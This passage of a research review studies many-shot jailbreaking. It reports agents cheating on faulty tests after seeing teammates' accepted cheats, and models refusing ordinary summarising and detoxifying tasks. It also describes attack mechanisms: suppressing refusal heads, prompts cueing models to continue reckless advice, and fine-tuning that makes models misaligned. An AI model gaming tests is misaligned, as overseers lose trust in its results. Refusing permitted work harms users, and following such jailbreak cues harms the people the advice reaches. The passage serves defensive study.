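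The same division shows up in individual heads. Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited in *ASGuard* (2025), traced much of a model's safety to a small set of heads and found that losing even one could severely weaken it. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (March 2026), Deng, Yang and colleagues studied an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They disabled influential heads one at a time in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They called a head a safety head if disabling it made the attack work more often, and a continuation head if disabling it made the attack work less often. Strengthening three safety heads in Llama cut the attack success rate on one set of requests from 16.0% to 4.4%. Strengthening three continuation heads instead raised it to 64.2%.

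Deng and colleagues used the reversed yes-or-no question to find out what the safety heads do. Without them, Llama recognised 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89.0%, so its safety heads mainly support recognition. Qwen recognised 97.1% with or without them. Strengthening them in Qwen made it refuse so readily that it could no longer give the reversed answers properly, which suggests its safety heads mainly carry out refusals. A defence designed around one model's heads may therefore not suit another model.

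They turned the finding into a defence by running the model three times for each token. One run was normal, one had stronger safety heads and one had stronger continuation heads. They then combined the scores that each run gave to every possible next token:

adjusted score = normal score + α·(score with stronger safety heads − score with stronger continuation heads)

Here α sets the strength of the correction. To avoid needing three runs, they trained a copy of the model to imitate the adjusted outputs. The table compares this copy with ordinary safety fine-tuning. The first two columns of figures show attack success on two sets of harmful requests, and the last two show scores for general knowledge (MMLU) and for following precise instructions (IFEval).

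| Model and training | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, original | 26% | 58% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 8% | 10% | 44.2% | 26.3% |
| Imitating the adjusted outputs | 9% | 12% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, original | 36% | 68% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 18% | 11% | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Imitating the adjusted outputs | 8% | 5% | 74.1% | 71.9% |

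The copies became much safer and followed instructions almost as well as before, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 13 points. This is an encouraging sign that a model can be made safer without becoming less responsive to its prompt. However, neither benchmark measures learning from many demonstrations, and writing a novelist's next scene might depend on the continuation heads that the correction works against. The experiments also cover only one kind of attack.

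### Signs of harm that outlast refusal

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (June 2026), Yin, Han and Li found that successful attacks leave in place some of the internal signs that a request is harmful. Without any such signs, stronger refusal heads would have nothing to respond to. They traced the refusal direction back to individual heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 2 7B Chat. They then compared each head's activity on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on the same harmful requests when an attack succeeded.

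Many of the heads that reacted to harmful requests reacted about equally under attack. In each model, around 20 were suppressed, mostly in early layers, and slightly fewer became more active, mostly in middle layers. The attacker's added text caused most of the change in both groups, while the harmful request itself affected them similarly.

To test whether suppression matters, Yin, Han and Li suppressed the early group of heads while the models read plain harmful requests. Llama 3 went from refusing almost everything to complying 99.5% of the time, and Llama 2 complied 83.7% of the time. Suppressing the same number of random heads produced compliance rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing these few heads is therefore enough to stop a model from refusing, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

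A detector that uses the surviving signs in activations across the network identified harmful prompts far better than the models' own refusals did, and it needed no extra training. On one set of disguised requests, the detector scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while Qwen 7B's refusals scored 0.48.

Although this activity persists, its average in the middle layers was 28% lower under attack than for plain harmful requests in Llama 3, and 44% lower in Llama 2. The measure also ignores sign, so it counts activity that works against refusal as well as activity that supports it. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction before the model starts to answer, and it proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together. *JailbreakLens* (2024) likewise found that every attack it tested weakened heads that signal refusal and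 strengthened heads that signal agreement.

It is also unclear how far the June result applies to many-shot jailbreaking. Yin, Han and Li pooled several kinds of attack, including many-shot prompts, and kept only the successful ones, which left 176 examples for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. In the SafeEnd experiments on activations, a harmful request came to resemble a harmless one after 16 demonstrations, so long attacks may weaken a model's recognition of harmful requests more than the pooled results suggest.

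### What a common law of learning shows

Bigelow and colleagues approached the question through behaviour. Their formula for the log-odds of a demonstrated behaviour, with its prior and its discounted evidence, also has a term for steering:

log-odds = b + g·n^(1−d) + a·m

Here m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit, so steering acts like a change in the prior.

They tested it on three malign personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), two nihilistic outlooks that training suppresses but that aren't necessarily harmful, and several traits that models adopt more readily, such as an interest in science. Each dataset had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. In the last task, which was unrelated to personas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to sort sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels swapped around.

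| What the demonstrations showed | Correlation between predicted and actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three malign personas and two nihilistic outlooks | 0.98 |
| Traits that the model adopts readily | 0.87 |
| Financial sentences with swapped labels | 0.96 |

All the correlations are for data not used to fit the formula. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, also reached a correlation of 0.98 on personas and needed fewer demonstrations to adopt them. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations would make a persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

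So the same law describes how a model picks up a psychopathic persona and an odd but harmless labelling scheme. This makes it less likely that harmful learning is a special process with its own dynamics. But, as with the similar power laws, two sets of attention heads could follow the same law without sharing any components.

The high correlations also don't rule out differences between tasks. Bigelow and colleagues predicted results at held-out steering strengths from results at the others. This supports the formula within each task, but doesn't show that parameters fitted to the psychopathy task would predict results on the sentiment task. Bigelow and colleagues also leave open how a model carries out the updating, and note that steering usually worked in only one layer or a few.

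Steering could test more directly whether harmful and benign learning share circuits. If a vector that lowers the prior for psychopathy did not affect the learning of swapped labels, at least the two priors would be separate. If it slowed the learning of both psychopathy and swapped labels, that would suggest shared components.

### Three hypotheses

Harmful and benign learning may use the same mechanism. The heads that infer a filing scheme from examples would also infer that the assistant complies with harmful requests, and refusal would be another habit that enough examples can override. A defence could then flatten the harmful curve only by making habits in general harder to override. The reused heads found by Ye and colleagues and the common law found by Bigelow and colleagues support this view. So does an experiment in which Gautam and colleagues trained a model not to answer as Hitler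 and found that it no longer answered as Einstein either. The failed attempts to block the attack by steering also support it, but only weakly.

Alternatively, a model may learn from harmful and benign examples through the same mechanism, with separate components that assess whether a request is harmful and control whether the model complies. Training could then strengthen this check without changing in-context learning, and a defended model could still describe the pattern in an attack while declining to follow it. Errors in the check would lead the model to refuse benign requests or comply with harmful ones. This hypothesis is supported by the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the signs of harm that persist after refusal stops, and the results of Deng and colleagues' imitation training.

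The mechanisms that learn from demonstrations may also be partly separate, with some heads specialising in harmful patterns. If so, a developer could lower the harmful slope by retraining a few heads, with almost no effect on benign tasks. The heads that Halawi and colleagues disabled look like candidates, but their test didn't distinguish harmful learning from other learning that contradicts a model's existing knowledge. Gautam and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. Disabling selected heads lowered compliance with disguised harmful requests while mostly preserving answers to harmless instructions, though weakening the same heads had small and inconsistent effects. Because the experiment measured compliance and not learning from demonstrations, the heads could equally be part of a check.

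For requests that a model can recognise as harmful, the evidence currently best fits a single mechanism that learns from both harmful and benign examples, with a separate check for harm. The fine-tuned Llama model that resisted many-shot attacks and still learned the parity task also fits this account. The check would help little against the insult attack, because the attack's questions are harmless. In that case, only the model's trained tendencies may counter the attack, and a shared mechanism without a separate check seems more likely. A defence that has no side effects when used against bomb-making requests might therefore still make a model worse at writing rude characters.

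### An experiment that would separate them

An easy first step would be to compare existing lists of heads. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in Llama 2 7B, and both 2026 studies identified safety heads in its chat version. *JailbreakLens* found the important heads in the same places in Llama and Vicuna models, which are instruction-tuned from Llama, so positions in the base and chat versions may well correspond. If many safety heads also had high function vector scores, that would weaken the case for a separate check. The two lists of safety heads would need careful interpretation, because Yin, Han and Li searched only the first 15 layers of Llama 2, while Deng and colleagues found their heads mostly in middle and late layers.

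The decisive experiment would disable or patch the same components in one model and measure both its harmful and its benign learning curves. No study published by early December 2026 seems to have done this. The hypotheses make different predictions:

| Intervention | One shared learner | Shared learner with a separate check | Partly separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the heads most important for benign learning | Both kinds of learning slow down | Both kinds slow down | Mainly benign learning slows down |
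| Disable the heads most important for learning harmful patterns | Both kinds slow down | Both kinds slow down | Mainly harmful learning slows down |
| Keep the harm-recognition heads as they are for the request alone | Compliance still rises with more demonstrations | Compliance stays low and benign learning is unchanged | Depends on whether there is also a check |

For the test in the last row, researchers would record the activity of the harm-recognition heads while the model reads a harmful request by itself, then copy that activity into a run where the same request follows hundreds of demonstrations. If compliance still rose, the demonstrations might be acting on the refusal step instead, so researchers would repeat the test with the heads that carry out refusals.

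Researchers would have to compare slopes, since heads that change only the intercept affect the model's starting point and not its learning. Replacing a head's output with its average would be safer than setting it to zero, which can disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. Researchers would also need to disable heads in groups, because backup heads can hide the effect of losing a few, and compare the results with those from disabling random heads in the same layers.

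If disabling the attention heads used in harmful learning stopped the model from adopting one-word answers but left it able to learn made-up codes, the mechanism shared by harmful and benign learning would be the one that overrides the model's default behavior.

The same method could show what a defence has changed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied models that misbehaved more widely after fine-tuning on harmful data. Replacing the outputs of five selected heads with those from the original model reduced the misbehaviour more than doing the same for random heads. Researchers could swap head outputs in this way between a model and a copy trained to resist many-shot jailbreaking. If restoring the safety heads' original outputs made the attack work again, the defence had strengthened a safety check. If the attack worked again only after they restored the heads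 used to learn from examples, the defence had probably weakened in-context learning itself.

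## Experiments that present the same harmful text as evidence or as behaviour to continue

Researchers can also test whether harmful and benign learning are separable without examining the model's internals, by keeping the harmful text fixed and changing how the prompt presents it. If a model imitates bad advice when it appears as an assistant's answers but not when it appears in a document, the model already has some way of reading harmful text without acting on it, and a defence could build on that.

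### Bad examples that change unrelated answers

Most of these experiments measure emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training data openly asked for it, for example for a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers.

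This failure differs from the one many-shot jailbreaking causes. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned.

Afonin and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produced emergent misalignment from the prompt alone. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the misalignment worse. Liu and colleagues thought this explanation left "context" too vague. The earlier prompts presented harmful answers as an assistant's replies and ended with a blank for the next reply, so they exposed the model to harmful text and prompted it to continue at the same time.

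### The same eight answers as demonstrations and as documents

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues wrote two prompts around the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. In the demonstration version, each piece of advice followed its question, and the prompt ended with an open slot for the assistant. In the document version, the advice appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. The model then answered one of 64 test questions.

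Liu and colleagues repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers on each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Advice in the prompt | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
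| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

In one matched pair, the question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. After the documents, it suggested learning a few phrases of the local language and getting to know people.

All ten sets of answers produced a gap on both topics, ranging from 11 to 44 points. Some of the test questions touched on money or physical risk, so part of the effect could have been further bad advice on the same topic. But on the 35 questions with no such link, demonstrations still produced misaligned replies 28.6% of the time for money and 31.4% for sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents.

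Human raters found the same pattern. Two people labelled 320 replies without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the replies misaligned after financial demonstrations and none after the corresponding documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%.

### What makes the model carry on

The two prompts differ in several respects. The documents have a heading, and they lack the questions and the open slot. Liu and colleagues therefore presented the same set of financial advice in eight ways and collected 128 replies from Gemini for each.

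| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, then an open slot | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
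| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself, so a defence that flagged every long run of questions and answers would be responding to the wrong feature. It would make the model refuse to mark the nursing student's exam and would still miss the case in the last row.

When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to imitate reckless advice, 54.3% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none when they asked it to imitate sensible advice of the same length and on the same topics. They concede that ordinary instruction-following would predict this, so the rows with an explicit instruction are less surprising than they look. The first row is closer to many-shot jailbreaking, where only the form of the prompt cues the model to continue.

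Liu and colleagues also conclude that harmful content is necessary, but that may hold only for prompts like theirs. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). Each fact was harmless, but together they pointed to a harmful character. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. In a reply to a reader, the researchers describe the effect as largely role-play, because the models often infer that the user wants them to take on a persona.

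### Who appears to have written the text

Liu and colleagues next put the advice into a real conversation history, in which built-in markers show the model who wrote each part. The advice appeared either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a tool the assistant had called. The user's final message was either neutral or asked the model to keep to the earlier pattern. The researchers tested Gemini and Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, with 105 replies for each combination.

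| Model and topic | Assistant's replies, neutral | Assistant's replies, "continue" | Tool output, neutral | Tool output, "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, money | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, money | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction wherever the advice came from, while Grok followed it only when the advice was presented as its own. Liu and colleagues subtracted the instruction's effect on tool output from its effect on the assistant's replies. The difference for Grok was 34.3 points for money and 17.1 for sports, compared with 2.9 and 0.0 for Gemini. Grok's figures are only suggestive, because they rest on three sets of advice and narrowly miss statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

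The neutral columns may matter more for many-shot jailbreaking. On the same 35 test questions, demonstrations written out as an imitation conversation made more than half of Gemini's replies misaligned in each of four layouts, but eight bad replies in its real history had almost no effect. This may be because a real history ends with a new question to answer, whereas the imitation ends with a blank to fill. The neutral wording of the final message could also explain it, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

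A human rater checked 80 replies from these later experiments. The rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had labelled misaligned and found 20 more, all from prompts that invited continuation. The percentages in the "continue" columns are therefore probably too low, particularly for Gemini.

### Retrieved documents and a system message

Many products search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt. Liu and colleagues built such a collection with equal numbers of reckless and sensible documents and retrieved eight for each question. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of Gemini's answers about money and 2.6% of its answers about sports were unsafe. These rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when the prompt contained instructions to follow the behaviour in the same documents. This result is closer to many-shot jailbreaking than the effect on unrelated questions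 is, because the answers were on the same topics as the documents. The effect on unrelated questions was weak for money, at 2.7% of replies compared with none, and was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues also tested a defence against two attacks that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, one of which falsely claimed authority. Without the defence, between 40.0% and 56.2% of Gemini's replies were misaligned. They then added a system message, which carries the developer's instructions to the model, marking the harmful block as untrusted evidence, and left the user's message unchanged. None of the 420 replies with the system message were misaligned.

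The model could still read the untrusted text. In a separate check, it found a verification code that appeared only there in all 64 attempts under every version of the defence. Without the defence, an attack that told it to ignore the evidence cut this to 15 out of 64.

Finding a code in the block is far easier than learning a task from examples. The system message tells the model to consult the block and not continue it, but the bank's old messages are useful only if the model continues them. If those messages were wrapped in the same way, the model might be able to quote an old filing code but refuse to assign a new one. Liu and colleagues did not test this, nor did they let an attacker adapt to the system message.

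### Models with no gap, and longer prompts

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies to either demonstrations or documents. Grok showed a gap between the two of 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 with false beliefs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points with false beliefs but almost none with financial advice. Smaller open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

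Liu and colleagues collected only 32 replies per prompt type from GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen3.5. A model that was misaligned as rarely as Kimi would give no bad replies in 32 about one time in eight. The lack of bad replies also doesn't show how these models resist. They may distinguish behaviour from evidence very well, refuse to imitate recklessness however it appears, or pay less attention to examples in general. Only a test of benign in-context learning on the same models would show whether they pay less attention to examples.

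Length is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to many-shot jailbreaking. With financial demonstrations, Gemini's misaligned replies went down as the prompt grew:

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |

Many-shot jailbreaking shows the opposite trend. Liu and colleagues report that refusals became more common in longer prompts, so Gemini may have recognised the pattern as an attack. But they used only one series of examples, and the later ones may have been less effective. The financial documents produced no misaligned replies at any length up to 64 documents, which is the kind of flat curve a defence should produce. We don't know whether it stays flat after several hundred documents.

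### Aiming a defence at continuation

Gemini and Grok already treat identical harmful text differently depending on how the prompt presents it. In the Bayesian account, a reasoner who knows that an attacker wrote the demonstrations should give them no weight, and the results for text presented as a document roughly match this. So a developer may be able to train a model to stop treating harmful text as its own past behaviour without teaching it to ignore the text, and the model could still read, summarise or classify it.

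Berczi and colleagues found that a model can learn a distinction like this from the prompt itself. They put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary assistant. Llama then took on the persona almost every time a question was tagged, but behaved more normally when it wasn't. When they tagged the ordinary answers instead, the pattern reversed.

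But benign in-context learning also depends on continuation. The model continues a pattern when it applies the bank's codes, follows the company's house style or writes the novelist's dialogue. A defence against continuation in general would preserve the model's ability to read text as evidence but damage this learning, which developers want to keep. The model therefore also has to distinguish which text it may continue.

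Some applications can supply that information. The bank could put its own examples in the system message, where the model may continue them, and mark text from customers as material to read. A customer who pasted in an invented conversation would then gain little from it. In an ordinary chat, the novelist's dialogue and the attacker's transcript both arrive in the user's message, so the model can't distinguish them by source and would have to judge their content.

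Models must also recognise sources reliably for this to work. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that models fine-tuned to distinguish the developer's text from the user's often relied on shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close the text was to the start of the prompt. More varied training data helped only partly. The researchers had more success when they marked the boundary between developer and user text by changing the position numbers that a model receives with each token.

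Long prompts may blur the boundary further. Anil and colleagues tried altering the speaker labels in their attack, which seemed to make it more effective. As demonstrations accumulated, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real ones. A model that keeps a pasted transcript apart from its own replies after eight examples may therefore confuse them after three hundred.

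### Cheating learned from teammates

Models can also pick up bad behaviour from their context when nobody is attacking them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Cheating included, for example, writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

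Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, just one accepted cheat in the record was enough to make GPT-4.1 cheat 86% of the time, up from 9%, while the rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose to 58% from 17%.

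The agents read the cheat in a file that recorded other agents' work, and nobody asked them to continue it. Text presented this way was almost harmless in the experiments on advice, but here GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time. When Vaid added a note saying that the record described what teammates had done and was for information only, it still cheated 80% of the time.

One likely reason for the contrast is that the record contained useful information. It showed that cheating code was accepted, and it supplied working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. Knowing what would be accepted mattered even without an example. Of 68 lone agents told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record and no such statement. A defence against continuing harmful text would not stop a model from using information in that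 text to reach a goal it already has.

Labels and warnings helped to some extent. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat had no label in the record and 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

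The tendency to cheat carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The cheating rate on the new problem was 70% if the first problem's record had shown an accepted cheat and 32% if that record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared without the original context, as one would expect of in-context learning.

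Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ranking when they gave models code from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. Copying rose from 52% with three examples to 85% with ten for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 69% to 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Opus 4.7 and Gemini copied a different type of cheat much less.

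Neither study measured what resistant models still learned from their teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 might have declined the cheat but adopted the team's naming conventions or a clever method from the same file, or it might have barely used the file. Researchers could test this by adding a harmless but unusual coding convention to the shared record and counting how many agents adopt it.

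## Legitimate tasks that put many harmful examples in the prompt

Some people have to fill a prompt with harmful text to do their jobs. A forum moderator may paste in 200 abusive messages to show a model which ones break the rules, and a detective may need a translation of a propaganda leaflet. A defence that taught models to distrust harmful text in general would affect these users most, although many of them are trying to prevent the same harms.

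| Task | What the prompt contains | Output wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying hate speech or scams | Messages, each with a label | A label for the next message |
| Reviewing conversation logs for abuse | Requests and an assistant's replies, each exchange with a verdict | A verdict on the next exchange |
| Removing the abuse from a message | Abusive messages, each with a polite version | A polite version of the next message |
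| Helping investigators | Extremist or criminal documents, perhaps with earlier translations | A translation or summary |
| Studying attacks | Transcripts of attacks | An explanation, or new attacks for testing a model |
| Writing training data for a safety filter | Abusive messages, sorted by type | New abusive messages |

A model can label, judge or politely rewrite vile examples without producing anything harmful. But if it translates a bomb manual or writes new abusive messages, the output is harmful whatever its purpose.

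### The same requests, labelled or answered

Suppose a moderator's prompt lists 200 requests for help with harassing someone, each labeled with the kind of harassment, and ends with a new request for the model to label in a word or two. An attacker's prompt lists the same 200 requests, each followed by an assistant's helpful answer, and ends with the same new request to get the model to write a plan for harassing someone.

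In the two-mode Bayesian account, both modes would label a threat as a threat, so 200 labels should barely change the odds of harmful compliance. Making the model learn less from the labels therefore doesn't improve a defence.

Log review looks more like the attack, because a company checking its assistant's logs may show the model whole exchanges, including the harmful answers, with a verdict after each. That prompt contains everything in the attacker's prompt plus 200 verdicts, so a detector that searched for harmful answers would block both. Models already judge single exchanges this way. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduces a safety filter, used GPT-4 to judge whether each request and reply in its data was harmful, then manually checked the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with human annotators.

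Gemini 3.1 Pro already distinguishes examples labelled as bad from examples to imitate, at least in short prompts, but training against many-shot jailbreaking might weaken this ability. Ackerman and Panickssery's parity task can't show whether their defended model would still learn a moderator's labels from examples of abusive messages.

### How much moderators gain from examples

For simple moderation, a partial loss of in-context learning might matter little. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested how well models detect illicit promotion online. When the models only had to classify a text as illicit or not, most of the benefit came from the first 16 to 32 demonstrations. For Bengali hate speech, *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) got better results with 3 examples per label than with 20, perhaps because the model failed to use the relevant examples in a long prompt.

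Some models need few or no examples. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did well with eight examples and with none. Its best accuracy was 94.4% on a hate speech dataset and 75.4% on a toxic comment dataset.

Examples are more useful when the task is subtle and the moderator chooses them well. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) studied hateful messages that avoid openly hateful language. Randomly chosen examples barely helped, but retrieving eight examples to suit each message worked better than standard in-context learning and some fine-tuned classifiers.

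Moderators with many categories have the most to lose if a defense weakens in-context learning. In *Seeing the Unseen*, accuracy on tasks with several categories kept improving as demonstrations were added, with no clear plateau. Much like the bank with its filing codes, a platform with 30 categories of its own defines them in ways a model can't guess from general knowledge. A model also can't guess what each user considers harmful, and *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) uses in-context learning to build filters that adapt to each user.

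### Refusals when the output would be harmless

Models sometimes refuse even when the user wants to make a text less harmful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the time on one dataset and 32.5% on another. The dataset with the most refusals names many more social groups, which probably leads models to overestimate how harmful a text is.

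If the name of a group can trigger a refusal, a moderator who counts refusals as votes for "hateful" would also remove harmless posts about the groups the rules are meant to protect.

Excluding refusals causes a different problem. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studied how models edit people's posts and removed every case in which a model refused. This was reasonable because a refusal isn't an edited post. But a moderation benchmark that did the same might leave out the most abusive messages, which a platform most needs to catch.

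### Translating and summarising harmful documents

Researchers disagree about whether a model should translate or summarise a harmful document. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that it should refuse, as a conscientious human would. They cite a professional code that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public, such as texts on making weapons.

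One study gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts and asked them to do nine ordinary tasks with each. On average, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 51% of the translations and 40% of the summaries. Across all nine tasks, it flagged 4% of outputs from Llama 3 8B, 22% from GPT-4 Turbo, 36% from GPT-5.2 and 39% from Gemini 3 Pro.

An accurate translation of a threat is a success for an investigator, but the moderation tool will probably flag it because the original was threatening, and Chu and colleagues treat every flagged output as a failure. An unflagged output may be a refusal or a translation that tones down the threat. The toned-down translation could do more damage than a refusal, because an investigator who can't read the original wouldn't notice the change.

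The results also varied by subject. Texts showing graphic violence led to flagged output on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for hate speech. People who study hate speech may therefore have more trouble getting faithful output than people who study violence.

In a smaller test on hate speech, telling the model to check the text for safety before translating it substantially reduced harmful output. A company whose customers never need such translations could add this instruction, so developers wouldn't have to train the model to refuse them for everyone.

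Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, fine-tuned two small Llama models from 2023 to refuse tasks such as summarising or translating harmful documents. They used up to 2,000 harmful documents, each paired with a task and a refusal, along with 20,000 harmless instructions. Their earlier work had found that safety training protected summarisation least. In this study, teaching the models to refuse to summarise harmful documents carried over best to other tasks.

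The table shows how often each model still summarised harmless documents after training on refusals from five tasks. Some of these documents came from a dataset about safety, and the others were ordinary news articles.

| Refusals in training | Llama 1, safety dataset | Llama 1, news | Llama 2, safety dataset | Llama 2, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
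| 500 | 83% | 29% | 87% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 9% | 90% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 54% | 9% | 93% | 97% |

When trained on 1,000 or more refusals, Llama 1 summarised fewer than one in ten news articles. It may have learned to refuse any task that came with a long document, because the harmless training examples were general instructions, not document tasks. Llama 2 avoided this problem, but when Fu and colleagues trained it to refuse on one task and tested it on the other four, it still processed at least 38% of harmful documents.

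### OpenAI's rule on text that the user supplies

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position to Chu and colleagues. In its October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text that the user has pasted in, even if the output would otherwise break its rules on restricted or sensitive content. These requests include translating, summarising, paraphrasing and classifying. The model must not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions for harmful activities.

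OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text gains little dangerous ability from a transformed copy, particularly when other tools can translate or reformat it. OpenAI also lists content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses.

The argument is weaker for translation than for classification. Translating a manual gives its information to someone who couldn't read the original, and a translation can reach new victims. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model translating an English text on bullying into French. OpenAI can reply that a bully could use ordinary translation software instead, so a refusal would only inconvenience the investigator.

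The rule doesn't override OpenAI's other policies. Separate rules on hateful and extremist content allow factual or analytical discussion but not endorsement. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which summarises the February 2025 version, models may not transform sexual content involving minors at all.

This policy may partly explain why GPT-5.2, from December 2025, produced more flagged output than the older GPT-4 Turbo. It can't explain everything, because one task asked models to extend the harmful text, and OpenAI's tool flagged 35% of GPT-5.2's extensions. On that task, GPT-5.2 scored 4.1 out of 5 for how closely it stuck to the supplied text, while every other model scored at least 4.8. GPT-5.2 may have added harmful material of its own, which the policy forbids. This is weak evidence, since a small model did the scoring and the added material may have been harmless.

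### When the wanted output is itself harmful

Suppose a company wants to train a filter that catches abusive messages. It has 200 real ones, sorted by type, and asks a model to write 2,000 more to make the training data more varied. The prompt has the same form as a many-shot attack, with harmful examples followed by a request for more. Judging the requested output doesn't distinguish it from an attack, because the messages are abusive and anyone who obtained them could send them to a real person.

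The Model Spec makes no "good cause" exception, so OpenAI's models should not supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also limits such research by requiring customers to get its authorization before training any AI model on Claude's output.

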